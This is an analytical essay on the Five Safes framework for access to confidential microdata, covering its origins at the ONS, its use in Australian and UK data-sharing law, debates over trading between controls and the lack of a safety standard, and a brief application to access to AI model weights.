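# Critiques of the Five Safes framework and of its use in data-sharing law

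## What the Five Safes framework is and where it came from

The Five Safes is a framework for deciding who may use confidential data, for what purpose and under what controls. It divides the decision into five dimensions: projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Felix Ritchie devised it at the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) around the start of 2003, to explain a planned research laboratory to the office's board. Statistical agencies from Mexico to New Zealand have since adopted it, and Australia and the United Kingdom have written it into law.

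### Useful records and the people in them

Most of the data concerned are microdata, which have one record for each person, household or business, rather than totals. Researchers want these records because they can show, for example, whether the people in a town who took a certain drug were the same people who later fell ill. Totals would give only the number of people in each group. *Five Safes*, a 2016 working paper by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, gives other examples, such as a charity checking whether the offenders it helps re-offend, or a tax department working out what a change in benefits would do.

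National statistical offices normally guarantee confidentiality to anyone who answers a survey, and patients and taxpayers expect it even without a guarantee. Removing names is not enough to protect confidentiality, because someone may still work out whom a record describes, usually by matching it with other information. This is called re-identification. Desai and colleagues give the example of a 109-year-old man living in Brussels, who is recognisable without his name. Someone with an internet connection and some time may be able to identify a less unusual person from a postcode, age, sex and occupation.

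De-identified data are data from which someone has removed or altered names and other identifying details, but definitions differ on how far the removal must go. *Not fit for Purpose* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020) explains that under Australia's Privacy Act 1988, information is de-identified only when it is no longer about anyone who is reasonably identifiable, and that privacy law does not restrict its use after that. Ritchie and Green (2020), in *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management*, use the word in a weaker sense, for microdata without direct identifiers such as names and health service numbers, whose subjects an unsupervised user could still reasonably identify. They reserve "anonymised" for data that carry no reasonable risk even in unrestricted use. A file that is de-identified in their sense can therefore still be personal information under the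 Act, which starts to matter once the framework is written into legislation.

Statistical disclosure control is a set of techniques for reducing these risks. Statisticians apply it to records before anyone analyses them, for instance by grouping ages into bands, and to results before publication, such as by withholding a table if any cell represents fewer than ten people. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a method of publishing results can satisfy, normally by adding random noise. The guarantee holds if including or leaving out any one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e to the power ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Differential privacy works best for totals and other aggregates, and the US Census Bureau adopted it for its 2020 census.

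A data custodian, the public body that holds the data and decides whether to share them, has many tools to choose from. Desai and colleagues observe that the traditional ones reflect opposite views of the user. A custodian that anonymises a file assumes that it cannot count on researchers to help protect the data, while one that hands over the file under a signed agreement relies on them to do so. Anonymising a file also takes a large effort once, whereas a supervised facility costs money every year. In the experience of Desai and colleagues, custodians often focused on one issue, such as the law or the computer system, and neglected the rest.

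### The five dimensions

A custodian using the framework works through one question for each dimension. In *The ‘Five Safes’*, a post for the public, Stokes (2017), the ONS's head of microdata access, described how the office dealt with each one in its own laboratory.

| Dimension | Question | ONS practice in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this an appropriate, lawful and ethical use of the data? | A panel reviews each proposal for ethics and public benefit; researchers must publish their results |
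| People | Can the custodian trust these users to handle the data properly? | Researchers prove their technical skills, pass a test after training and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Settings | Does the place or system of access limit unauthorised use? | Users have no email, internet or printer; software records every keystroke and mouse-click |
| Data | How much could the data themselves reveal about individuals? | Staff remove names, addresses and other direct identifiers |
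| Outputs | Could the published results disclose anything confidential? | Two members of staff check the results independently before releasing them |

The name of each dimension usually begins with "safe", as in "safe people" or "safe data". Desai and colleagues stress that safety "is a measure, not a state". "Safe data" names a scale on which the custodian rates a dataset, and a dataset with a low rating may still be part of an acceptable arrangement. Desai and colleagues do not prescribe a rating method, so one custodian might calculate a probability of re-identification and another might make a judgement between "very low" and "very high". They borrow Steve McEachern's comparison of the framework to a graphic equaliser, the row of sliders on a stereo that a listener adjusts separately to get a pleasing sound.

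The method has two steps. The custodian first considers each dimension separately. For example, an agency deciding whether epidemiologists may use a dataset should first answer yes or no to whether the research is a proper use of the data, assuming that suitable people, systems and checks are available. Desai and colleagues consider "it depends on the computer system" a bad answer, because the choice of system has no bearing on whether the use is proper. The agency then considers all five dimensions together and may still refuse, perhaps because no secure system exists.

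The framework does not set an order for the questions. Ritchie prefers to leave data until last because the other controls take money or effort, while removing detail limits the research itself. A custodian who already knows who will use the data, where and for what purpose can avoid removing more detail than necessary. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) describes this order as a suggestion, not a rule, because the detail in a dataset is sometimes fixed in advance and the other controls have to fit around it.

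### From one laboratory to legislation

The framework started as a description of a single facility, the ONS's Virtual Microdata Laboratory. The laboratory was a secure research environment, a physical room or remote system where approved users analyse data they cannot freely take away. The proposal put to the ONS board in 2003 had four dimensions: projects, people, settings and outputs. It did not include "safe data" because the model covered only that laboratory and the detailed records in it. According to Hildenbrand (2025), in *Data Sharing in the Australian Public Sector*, those records came from confidential surveys of businesses and were not personal information. She counts this against the framework's later use for records about people.

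The ONS had added the fifth dimension by 2008 (Desai and colleagues give 2007), so that the model could describe everything the office released, including files that anyone could download. Some American versions still have four dimensions because the NORC Data Enclave, a US research facility, adopted the model in 2005. The model was then called the "VML security model", after the laboratory's initials. The name "Five Safes" came from New Zealand in the early 2010s. Desai and colleagues trace it to a Google search by an unknown New Zealander in 2013, while *Using the Five Safes*, a page on the framework's website, credits the data laboratory at Statistics New Zealand.

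The new name was catchier than the old one but easier to misread. Some organisations thought it meant that an arrangement had to be safe, in the everyday sense, in every respect. The 2016 paper by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, written partly to correct this mistake, was the first detailed account of how to use the framework. Green and Ritchie concede that the paper is "clearly a draft", but other writers still cite it more than any other description of the framework.

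By then the framework was spreading quickly. Green and Ritchie found two references to it in the academic literature for 2014 and 96 for 2022. The statistical offices of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway now use it to describe their research facilities, and France's secure data centre fitted the framework to its existing rules to make comparison with other countries easier. Bailie and Gong report in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) that a US federal advisory committee has recommended wider use of the framework across government.

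Australia adopted the framework most extensively. Its Bureau of Statistics reorganised its strategy around the framework in 2015, and South Australia wrote it into law the following year. In 2017, after an inquiry into government data, the Productivity Commission recommended that the rest of the federal government follow the Bureau. The Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 grew out of that recommendation and turns the five dimensions into five "data sharing principles". In the UK, the research provisions of the Digital Economy Act 2017 follow the same pattern without naming the framework.

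### One dataset released three ways

Green and Ritchie illustrate the framework with a single dataset that a custodian could release as an open file, as a licensed download or through a secure research environment. The table shows how strong the controls are in each dimension.

| Release | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open file | None | None | None | None | Very high: full anonymisation |
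| Licensed download | Some: online application | Some: licence | Some: online guidance | None | High: for example, little geographical detail |
| Secure research environment | High: application with human review | High: compulsory training | High: isolated system | High: staff review every output | Minimal: de-identification only |

Suppose the dataset is a survey of workers that records each person's age, occupation, earnings and neighbourhood. If the custodian posts it on the internet, anyone can download it, including someone with bad intentions, and the custodian won't know who did or why. The custodian can therefore protect the data only by changing the file before release. It might delete the neighbourhoods, put ages and earnings into broad bands and publish only a small sample of the records. The US Census Bureau, for example, publishes samples of 1% and 5% from its American Community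 Survey. If the neighbourhoods are deleted, nobody can use the open file to study them.

With a licensed download, the custodian knows who the users are, has their agreement to some conditions, and is fairly confident in their honesty and competence. But the file sits on the researcher's own computer, where people forget rules and make mistakes, and nobody checks tables before publication. The custodian can therefore leave in somewhat more detail than it would in a public file, perhaps the region where each worker lives but not the neighbourhood.

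In the secure research environment, the records can keep neighbourhoods and exact ages, and only names and other direct identifiers are removed. ("De-identification" in the last row of the table has the statistician's weaker sense.) The records would be far too revealing to post online, but they are acceptable here because a reviewer has approved the project, the users have been trained, the system keeps the file inside the environment, and staff inspect whatever leaves.

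Custodians can offer the same data through more than one route. Desai and colleagues list eight routes by which people could access ONS data, and the UK's Quarterly Labour Force Survey was available through seven of them. They do not rank the routes because, in their view, an open file with little detail and a restricted file with a great deal of detail serve different users.

This is trading between dimensions, where the custodian accepts weak control in one because control in another is strong. Green and Ritchie allow a dimension to have no controls, so long as the combination is appropriate. Filling in their table takes a good deal of judgement, however. Bailie and Gong rated similar kinds of release and put the protection of an open file under outputs, reasoning that such a file is already a publication. They scored control over outputs "very high" and control over data "low". The precautions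 are much the same in both tables but appear under different headings.

Bailie and Gong also rate a newer arrangement, in which the custodian gives researchers a synthetic dataset, made of artificial records that resemble the real ones. The researchers write and test their analysis on it, and the custodian then runs their code on the confidential data and checks the results before releasing them. The US Census Bureau has used this method for a long-running survey of household income. Bailie and Gong rate it "medium" for control over data and "high" for projects and outputs.

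### Critics and defenders

The best-known critique of the framework is a 2020 paper by Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, which appeared while the Australian government was consulting on its Bill. They argue that the framework supplies no standard of safety, that weakness in one dimension undermines the others, and that a custodian can apply it without describing an attacker. In 2025 Hildenbrand, a doctoral researcher in law who also manages data sharing for a Victorian government department, adopted much of their argument and used it to criticise the Australian Act. The framework's main defenders are Ritchie, Green and colleagues at the University of the West of England. They reply that the critics have mistaken a relative scale for an absolute standard, and that bad decisions made under the framework are failures of implementation. This group includes the framework's designer and trains people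 to use it, so they know it better than anyone but also have the largest stake in it. Bailie and Gong blame some of the confusion on the literature, which often fails to separate a theory of where disclosure risk comes from and some loose advice on managing it.

### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Weight access is permission for outsiders to work directly with those numbers, usually inside a facility that the developer or a third party controls. Writing on the Five Safes already mentions trained models, chiefly as something a researcher may want to take out of a secure environment. Green and Ritchie, for example, include machine-learning models among the things that "safe outputs" now covers. With weight access, the weights would instead be the confidential material inside the environment. A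 developer would then face a choice much like a data custodian's, because outsiders can study a model more closely with the weights than through its answers alone, but nobody can retrieve a leaked copy. As with data, the options range from public download through licensed release to a supervised facility, and each involves decisions about projects, people, settings, the level of detail offered and what may leave. Anyone drafting rules for such access could use the Five Safes as a ready-made scheme, with two decades of use behind it and statutes to copy from.

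## Whether strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another

The argument for trading between dimensions is that only the overall use of the data needs to be safe. The UK Health Data Research Alliance's *Five Safe Framework*, guidance from a group of health, care and research organisations, describes the dimensions as "adjustable controls rather than binary settings". McEachern compares them to the sliders on a graphic equaliser, so a custodian who has doubts about the users can compensate with a more secure setting or by removing more detail from the records.

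In an example from Desai and colleagues, a statistical office that has built a facility able to withstand most hacking can give its researchers minimal training. They regard any further training as a bonus, but an expensive and unnecessary one.

Culnane and colleagues object that a strong control may not stay strong when another is weak. They consider a user whom the custodian has not vetted thoroughly, and ask whether stronger controls in each of the other four dimensions would make up for the poor vetting.

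### Trying to compensate for a poorly vetted user

The most secure setting is a guarded room with isolated computers, but Culnane and colleagues doubt that any custodian would let a poorly vetted person into one. Such rooms are secure partly because their managers admit only people they have checked closely. A remote system is easier to enter, and its protection depends on the user's cooperation. The records stay on the custodian's server but appear on the user's screen, so a dishonest user can record the screen and use software to turn the recording back into data. An outsider who breaks into an honest user's computer can do the same.

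Even in a secure environment, a determined user can memorise a few facts. Culnane and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis, by two of them and Vanessa Teague, of an ONS method for linking records. An analyst could feasibly have targeted an individual using only remembered information and the usual tools of a secure environment. Culnane and colleagues conclude that the protections inside such an environment must be close to those needed outside it.

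That conclusion is too strong, because a strong setting limits what an untrustworthy user can take, though by less than it would if the user cooperated. A user who relies on memory can take out a few facts, while one who has downloaded the file can copy it all. Culnane and colleagues also accept that remote access keeps the file from someone who steals a laptop. They call screen recording "easy" in one paragraph and "costly and risky" in the next. Desai and colleagues share some of the worry about remote systems, which give researchers more freedom to misuse them. They consider electronic logs a better safeguard than cameras, which staff do not usually watch.

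Closer review of projects does little to stop a user who lies. The applicant writes the project description, so a malicious applicant can describe acceptable research, obtain the data and do something else. The custodian may never learn of the misuse, and if it does, banning that person does not undo the harm. Culnane and Rubinstein (2020), in *Consultation Response “Data Availability and Transparency Bill”*, imagine an approved organisation that uses shared records to train a model for targeted advertising and then deletes the records. Projects proposed in good faith can also drift from their plans. For example, a company without access might offer to collaborate with a research team so that the team links the company's data to the sensitive records.

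Culnane and colleagues add that a trustworthy person would not propose an unsafe project, which would make project review largely a repeat of the check on people. But a trustworthy researcher can propose a bad project in good faith. Vetting the researcher would not reveal that a study's data are too poor to support reliable statistics, or that the study might give a damaging impression of the people in the records, both problems that Desai and colleagues mention.

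Removing detail from the data looks more promising, since users cannot leak details, such as a person's neighbourhood, that are not in the file. Culnane and colleagues answer that custodians have often wrongly thought a file was safe. One of their examples is k-anonymity, a rule that each record must share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. Someone who knows only those details has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right record. But the custodian must decide which details count as identifying, and so must guess what the user knows or can look up. If the user knows more than the custodian guessed, the true risk is higher than the calculated one.

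Desai and colleagues suggest that the safest data might have k set at ten, with every categorical variable treated as identifying. For a licensed file, they suggest setting k at three and treating only age, gender and detailed geography as identifying. The looser rule makes sense if licensed users will not try to identify people from the remaining details, so this control over data depends partly on trust in the users.

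Differential privacy depends much less on trust. Its guarantee holds even if the custodian publishes the method, and Bailie and Gong say it allows a custodian to scrutinise people less, "at least in a heuristic way". Culnane and colleagues go further and say that a custodian who uses it to release aggregate statistics no longer needs the Five Safes. Bailie and Gong disagree, because the mathematics does not depend on what the records are about. It applies in the same way to a list of patients with a stigmatised disease and a coffee shop's log of customers' dairy preferences, provided the two have the same structure. Someone still has to decide how strong the guarantee should be for each.

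Checks on outputs remain, but outside the most secure facilities researchers produce and control their own results, so the checks are only as reliable as the researchers. Where the custodian's staff do the checking, they may stop a revealing table, but they see only what the user submits and would miss a photograph of the screen. Honest users also affect how well the checks work. Desai and colleagues want checkers to use judgement instead of applying fixed rules, and say that this works only if the researchers have also learned the rules.

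### The house of cards

Culnane and colleagues conclude that the dimensions are more like a house of cards than a graphic equaliser, because the failure of one can bring down others. Security engineers try to avoid this through defence in depth, which means using several barriers so that getting past one does not help an attacker with the next. A single dishonest user may be able to defeat most of the Five Safes' controls, so the framework may not provide defence in depth even though it has five kinds of control.

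In most of the dependencies they find, another dimension depends on people. Misjudging people could undermine all four other dimensions, but they find it hard to see how a failure in projects could undermine the people dimension.

Culnane and colleagues also describe a dependency in the other direction, in which the setting affects how people behave. Many breaches of trust begin with curiosity about a neighbour, friend or partner, and the temptation is greatest when the user is unlikely to get caught. People behave better if the custodian regularly audits queries. This is evidence that the dimensions are not independent, as Culnane and colleagues argue, but it also supports their opponents, because a stronger setting here makes up for less reliable people.

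Strengthening one dimension can also weaken another. The great majority of the breaches by academic researchers that Desai and colleagues considered were mistakes. In the next largest group, researchers deliberately avoided inconvenient rules but had no wish to identify anyone. Tighter restrictions frustrate users and make such evasion more likely, so a custodian who tightens control over settings may end up with less reliable people.

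The house of cards metaphor therefore describes malicious users better than careless ones. A system without email will stop a careless researcher with little training from sending a file to the wrong address, but it will not stop a malicious one from photographing the screen.

### What "independent" means

The framework's defenders have not always been clear about the independence of its dimensions. Desai and colleagues headed one of their two precepts "Dimensions are independent" and called this independence essential to the framework's usability. They meant that in the first step of the method, a custodian answers each question without first answering the others. Bailie and Gong use "conceptually independent" in a similar sense, to mean that a change in one dimension need not force a change in another.

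Compensation requires a different kind of independence, in which one control keeps working when another is weak. A custodian cannot establish that by considering the questions separately. The two meanings are easy to confuse. OpenSAFELY's *Safe data access*, part of the documentation for a platform for research on health records, simply lists "5 independent dimensions".

Green and Ritchie rejected the stronger kind of independence in 2023. For simplicity they considered only people and settings. Talk of trade-offs, they wrote, assumes this model:

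safe use = f(people, setting)

They proposed this one in its place:

safe use = f(people | setting, setting | people)

The vertical bar means "given". How likely a person is to make a mistake may depend on the computer system, and how well the system's controls work may depend on the person's training. Green and Ritchie call the result a complex, non-linear model with unknown values throughout. Their notation is informal. The first formula does not strictly assume independence, because a function of people and setting can already include any interaction between the two. They reject a simpler model in which a custodian scores people and settings separately and then adds or multiplies the scores.

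They also point out that kinds of access differ in discrete steps, whereas the sliders of an equaliser suggest a continuous range. A secure research environment poses different risks from a licensed download, and ethical approval affects each differently. Once a file is on someone's own computer, the custodian can improve the training or tighten the licence, but no number of such improvements will make the download equivalent to a supervised facility.

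### Whether the reply answers the critics

Green and Ritchie have accepted the critics' factual premise that the dimensions depend on one another. Their example, a computer system whose controls depend on the user's training, is the kind of dependency the critics describe. They presented the formula to explain why nobody should try to calculate safety by adding up the dimensions, not to answer Culnane and colleagues, whom they criticise for treating "safe" as an absolute standard.

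Another of their examples concerns remote job systems, where users send in code and receive results. Some researchers had found disclosure risks in these systems and suggested restricting the outputs. Ritchie responded that the problem lay with the researchers, and Green and Ritchie say that controls on people might therefore work better.

They argue that strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another even when the dimensions depend on each other. They say the custodian deals with this dependence when considering all five dimensions together, for example by asking whether its assumptions about training still hold, given the computer system it has designed. This answer is reasonable, and it shows that the critics were wrong if they thought the framework required five unconnected decisions.

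However, considering each dimension alone first makes it harder to assess them jointly afterwards. *Using the Five Safes* tells the designer of a setting to make assumptions about researchers' training and incentives, confident that the custodian can meet them. A setting designed this way may work very well for trained and willing researchers and badly for anyone else. If the custodian later uses a "high" rating for the setting to excuse a low rating for people, it is relying on the setting in circumstances the designer assumed would not arise. Neither Desai and colleagues nor Green and Ritchie set out a step for recording which controls depend on such assumptions.

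Existing facilities may seldom run into this problem, because their controls tend to be strong or weak together. Ritchie and Kendal, in the briefing note *Data Access Spectrum*, say that controls on people, projects, settings and outputs typically work together. They combine them into a single scale of "procedural controls", which become stricter as the data become more detailed. Desai and colleagues had already drawn a similar scale, but warned that it fits remote job systems and synthetic data less well.

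If that is right, the equaliser in effect has two sliders, one for the data and one for everything else, and custodians mostly trade one off against the other. This fits the critics' remark that nobody lets a poorly vetted person into a guarded room, and it makes their argument less damaging to existing facilities. The danger is greater for a custodian designing something new, who may take the guidance as permission to set all five dimensions separately.

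### Putting numbers on the dependence

In the 2021 paper *On a disclosure probability statement for the 5 safes framework*, Tam derived an upper limit on the probability of disclosure when all five controls are in place. The limit is the lowest probability of disclosure under any single control, multiplied by a risk ratio for each of the other four. A risk ratio of 0.5 means that a control halves the risk. In an invented example, if the strongest control alone leaves a 1% chance of disclosure and each of the others halves the risk, the limit is 1% × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06%. Tam suggested that a statistical office calculate the probability for every combination of controls, then choose the combination that restricts the data least while still meeting its confidentiality requirements.

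Green and Ritchie object that Tam assumes independent dimensions, "one of the few things the Five Safes are very definitely not". They are right that the multiplication can give too low a figure when one control's failure makes another's more likely. But Tam's assumption was understandable, because Ritchie had co-written the paper with the heading "Dimensions are independent". Tam also suggested merging controls when the assumption does not hold, which Green and Ritchie do not mention. Merging people and settings, for example, would avoid counting the same protection twice. It would also leave fewer dimensions to trade off against each other, and merging might leave only two if Ritchie and Kendal are right about how controls vary together.

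A simpler illustration, again with invented figures, shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 1% of users are malicious, and that a malicious user must defeat two further controls to leak any records. If each control fails 10% of the time, independently of the other and of who the user is, the proportion of users who leak data is:

1% × 10% × 10% = 0.01%

That is one user in 10,000. But malicious users look for ways around controls. Suppose that they defeat the first 80% of the time and, having done so, defeat the second 90% of the time:

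1% × 80% × 90% = 0.72%

Leakage is now 72 times higher, although the proportion of malicious users is the same. To get leakage back to 0.01% through vetting alone, the custodian would have to reduce the proportion of malicious users from 1% to about 0.014%, or one user in 7,200.

A custodian who accurately measured the first control's overall failure rate from past use could still badly overestimate its protection against malicious users. If the control failed for 80% of malicious users and about 9.3% of everyone else, its overall failure rate would still be 10%, because malicious users are so rare.

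A strong control can make up for a weak dimension only if it does not depend on that dimension. If the weak dimension is people, removing neighbourhoods from a file can compensate, because the deletion works the same way whoever holds the file. Project review cannot do so when the reviewer has only the applicant's word to rely on. A remote system can make up for careless users but largely not for malicious ones, so a custodian needs to know which kind of weakness it is trying to address.

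Custodians can sometimes redesign a control so that it relies less on analysts' behaviour. Boniface, Carmichael and colleagues (2022), in *The Social Data Foundation model*, propose a platform for linking health and social care records, where analysts can work only through programs that enforce each data provider's licence. If a provider forbids linking its records to others, the linking program cannot open them, whereas an ordinary licence would rely on the analyst to obey that rule. Custodians would still have to trust analysts not to misuse results that the licence allows.

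### Limits on trading

Some writers would let custodians adjust the controls but rule out certain combinations. Green and Ritchie report that Boniface and colleagues have been working on a classification with "red lines". One is that data released without restriction must be fully anonymised. This fits the test above, since an open file has no other control to make up for weak anonymisation. Another is that a project must have a demonstrable ethical basis, and if it lacks one, the rest of the proposal doesn't matter.

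The platform that Boniface and colleagues designed has a similar stop. Its software assesses the risk of re-identification. If the risk is unacceptable, the software denies access until someone has made further checks and removed more identifying detail. When a query draws on several providers, the software assesses each provider's results, then the linked results, and then the final analysis. The repeated assessments are needed because two sets of results that are acceptable separately may identify someone when combined.

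Other proposals would also settle some questions in advance. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *the success and potential evolution of the 5 safes model* suggests that data owners publish any "hard-line restrictions" on what they will approve. Green and Ritchie mention two others. McEachern has proposed "safe groups", combinations of controls that would automatically count as safe for a class of uses, and Statistics Canada has been mapping which users may have which data.

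Green and Ritchie are less welcoming to Groos and van Veen's proposal for a separate "safe law" dimension, which would have to meet an absolute standard because nobody may trade away compliance with the law. They reply that modern data protection laws themselves combine several kinds of control and recognise that absolute standards are impossible to prescribe. This describes many legal duties fairly, but it doesn't show that a custodian could make up for an outright legal prohibition with more secure computers.

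In *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, Ritchie and Tava propose changing the framework's structure to put the purpose of the project first. Ritchie had long asked people on his training courses to rank the five dimensions, and they had made good arguments for putting each one first. The Australian government's consultation on data sharing changed his and Tava's thinking, because most of the concerns raised there were about projects. People asked who decides what is in the public interest, and how anyone would prevent data from being reused for unapproved purposes.

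Ritchie and Tava conclude that projects raise the "big conceptual questions", while people, settings and outputs concern how to put the answers into practice, and data still come last. Ritchie and Tava see no reason to take a project further unless the custodian can define its scope, users and duration and show that its likely benefits outweigh the costs and reasonable risks.

Putting projects first makes sense because the project dimension deals with a different kind of harm. Secure computers and honest researchers can prevent a leak, but the use of the records may still be improper. Green and Ritchie note that several other writers also put projects first, but maintain that no dimension has inherent precedence.

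Putting purpose first still allows strength in one dimension to offset weakness in another. Ritchie and Tava would make data available when the expected benefit to society outweighs the potential loss of privacy to the individual, and they admit that many of the costs and benefits are unmeasurable. A custodian who is enthusiastic about a project could therefore use its promised benefits to justify weak controls elsewhere. The new order does prevent a custodian from excusing a bad project because the computer system is good, but the custodian still has to rely on the applicant to say what the project is, and the applicant may lie.

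## Whether the framework sets any standard of safety

A custodian who lets strong controls make up for weak ones needs to know how much protection is enough overall, and the Five Safes does not set that level. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's own test, given in its guide *The Five Safes framework*, is whether the controls are collectively "appropriate and adequate to manage the risk". Two custodians could apply that test to the same request and reach opposite answers without either misapplying the framework.

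Culnane and colleagues object that the framework relies on the idea of safety without any objective standard for measuring it. Complete safety is easy to achieve but useless, since a custodian could make people "safe" by giving nobody access and data "safe" by deleting them. Every workable arrangement is less than completely safe, and nobody has defined a scale for measuring how safe it is. Culnane and colleagues doubt that many different organisations could apply such a scale consistently even if it existed.

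They find the same gap in the data dimension. Differential privacy and cryptography offer protection that a custodian can state precisely, at least for some uses. But the framework does not favour them over weak de-identification, and an organisation can declare data safe that have no protection against re-identification. A custodian may also keep blurring or suppressing detail, which makes the data less useful and adds protection that is hard to measure.

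Hildenbrand similarly complains that, for settings, the framework does not require compliance with any independent security standard. Her examples include ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and the Essential Eight, the Australian government's list of basic cyber defences. When Australia's privacy regulator investigated data breaches at Sony and Epsilon in 2011, it found that both companies had met the legal duty to take reasonable steps, at least partly because they complied with ISO 27001.

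Without defined levels, an organisation can simply write something under each of the five headings. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Building confidence in the handling and use of data* recommends the Five Safes to UK statistics producers as a template for public statements about data protection. Organisations must judge for themselves which steps each area needs. A completed template therefore shows that an organisation has considered all five areas, but not that it has done enough in any of them.

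Hildenbrand gives an example from research by Emma Day and colleagues. The UK's Department for Education believed it was fully complying with the Five Safes while it shared children's personal information with companies in breach of privacy law. Of 84 disclosures to commercial bodies, 18 included names, addresses or other identifying details.

### The word "safe"

Desai and colleagues chose the word "safe" deliberately. In a passage that Hildenbrand quotes, they say they wanted to break down the division between safe and unsafe and make safety a relative concept. They compare an access system to a meal. Diners judge a Michelin-starred restaurant on taste and appearance, and a kebab van on calories, price and convenience, so both can succeed by different standards.

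The comparison leaves out food hygiene, where the restaurant and the van must both meet a minimum set by someone else. Desai and colleagues refer to minimum standards but leave the custodian to set them. They list four levels of checking for projects, but do not say which level a given dataset needs: none, a record of who the users are, a checklist of legal and ethical requirements, and scrutiny by experts. They also warn that stricter review can be worse for society, because it may stop valuable research.

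Green and Ritchie accuse Culnane and colleagues of attacking a straw man. They say the critics take "safe" to mean absolutely safe, show that absolute safety is impossible, and think they have refuted the framework. The accusation is partly fair, because Culnane and colleagues ask what the other four dimensions are for if the data are already safe, which is a problem only if "safe" is absolute. But they also say outright that safety is a position on an undefined scale. Their main complaint is that the framework does not define that scale, and replying that safety is relative does not address this.

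Critics also worry about the effect of the word "safe", which makes an activity sound more approachable than "low risk" does. *Using the Five Safes* concedes that the name "can be misleading", and Hildenbrand suspects that public servants who apply the framework may not realise that "safe" is relative. Green and Ritchie have found that "dimensions of control" is a more meaningful description for data holders and the public. Using that phrase more widely would remove some false reassurance, but it would not specify how much control a custodian should apply.

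### Whether the fault lies in the implementation

Green and Ritchie accept much of the criticism about box-ticking. They call the framework "an empty structure, by design". They imagine a custodian who skips ethical review because it trusts the users, accepts their word that they will store the data safely, and removes no detail because its staff could not find anyone they knew in the file. Green and Ritchie say this custodian is still using the Five Safes, but badly. They also mention a UK government organisation that describes itself as "Five Safes compliant", a claim they consider meaningless. They blame the implementation in such cases, not the framework.

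Both sides therefore agree that addressing all five headings does not prove that an arrangement is safe. Green and Ritchie do not regard this as a defect, because they see the framework as something to use alongside principles-based regulation. Under that approach, a regulator sets goals and specifies what evidence would show that an organisation has met them, and the organisation chooses its own methods. Compliance is checked through accreditation, or official approval given in advance. Their example of a principles-based standard for settings is that an organisation should follow ISO 27001 practices and demonstrate the integrity of its chosen system.

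That example shows that the framework can accommodate an independent standard, but Hildenbrand is right that it does not require one. The standard has to come from outside the framework, and a custodian can complete all five headings without noticing that it is missing.

Hildenbrand replies that Green and Ritchie dismissed the critics "without analysis". This accurately describes their direct response to Culnane and colleagues, which is one sentence long and does not discuss the framework's lack of preference for strong technical measures. But in the same article they give five reasons against trying to measure safety. These bear directly on the demand for an objective standard, and Hildenbrand does not work through them.

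Her more damaging criticism is that the Australian scheme relies on mid-level public servants to make these judgements about sensitive records. No established profession trains people for the task, and she thinks such subjective decisions are unlikely to be consistent.

People who want the framework to succeed have reported the same difficulty. PRiAM's *Privacy Risk Assessment Framework* comes from a UK research project that interviewed lawyers, academics and people who run secure research facilities. Interviewees repeatedly described problems working across organisations, which PRiAM attributes partly to subjective risk assessment and different appetites for risk. *CADRE Five Safes Framework* (McEachern, 2021) reports wide variation in how people interpret each dimension.

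Poor implementation alone cannot easily explain why well-intentioned users differ this much. PRiAM adds that nobody can assess whether an organisation is using the framework effectively without details of how it dealt with each dimension.

Competence would still be necessary under a firmer standard. Hildenbrand describes the regulator's investigation of a 2015 breach at the dating site Ashley Madison. The company had security safeguards, but it lacked a security policy, a process for managing risk and adequate staff training, and the regulator found that it had not taken reasonable steps.

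### The case against measuring safety

Green and Ritchie call the lack of quantitative measures "an essential strength of the model". They argue that no dimension has a meaningful unit of measurement, let alone one that all five could share. A custodian assessing a project cannot know most of the figures it would need to compare the lives that linked records could save with the cost of a breach. The risk of re-identification, though a natural candidate for a common measure, does not by itself show whether an arrangement is good enough, because a custodian can almost always reduce that risk by spending more.

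Two of Green and Ritchie's other reasons are that the dimensions depend on each other and that kinds of access differ in discrete steps. Both also count against adding up separate scores. They consider the disclosure risk in a single dataset the most objective measure in the field. Software can calculate it to many decimal places, but the answer depends on what the analyst assumes about the attacker. Some events also cannot be modelled, such as a researcher recognising someone by chance or an authorised user selling market-sensitive information. The calculations are useful for comparing two versions of a file, but Green and Ritchie do not trust them as estimates of what will happen in practice.

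Their last reason is what they call a "Hawthorne effect", in which the design of a system changes how people behave in it. For instance, the way a custodian introduces researchers to its rules affects how they respond. A custodian might also measure how often users break the rules, tighten the rules in response, and so annoy users into breaking them more often, in which case the original measurement would no longer describe the system.

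Green and Ritchie also worry that people trust numbers more than words, whether or not that trust is justified. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the public debated whether the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) was above or below one, but hardly anyone outside science discussed how uncertain the estimates were.

These arguments work well against a single safety score but less well against minimum requirements within each dimension. A rule that two members of staff must check every output needs no common unit. Green and Ritchie themselves list a possible fixed rule for every dimension, such as following the government's standard for computer systems. The Hawthorne effect is as much a problem for an official who judges a risk to be "low" as for a statistician who calculates it.

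Their position on differential privacy is similar. They cite work by Bailie showing that it can solve the problem of disclosive outputs, but that a custodian should choose the strength of the guarantee in light of the other controls. That is a good reason not to fix one value of ε for every release, but it does not explain why a custodian should be free to choose weak de-identification when differential privacy would serve the same purpose.

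Ritchie also co-wrote a more numerical version of the framework in *The Five Safes of Risk-Based Anonymization* (Arbuckle and Ritchie, 2019). Arbuckle and Ritchie work through a healthcare scientist's request for data, using statistical estimates of risk as "objective support" for the choice of controls. This fits Green and Ritchie's later view that models can provide supporting evidence, but it is harder to reconcile with their remark that "claims to objectivity are spurious".

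### The Australian Computer Society's scores

In a submission to the statutory review of the Australian Act, the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2025) called the lack of quantification a "critical flaw". The ACS, a professional body for information technology workers, has been developing a numerical alternative since 2017. Its 2018 guide, *Privacy in Data Sharing*, introduced a "Data Safety Factor" with recommended thresholds and gave each of the five dimensions a series of levels that a custodian could, in principle, quantify.

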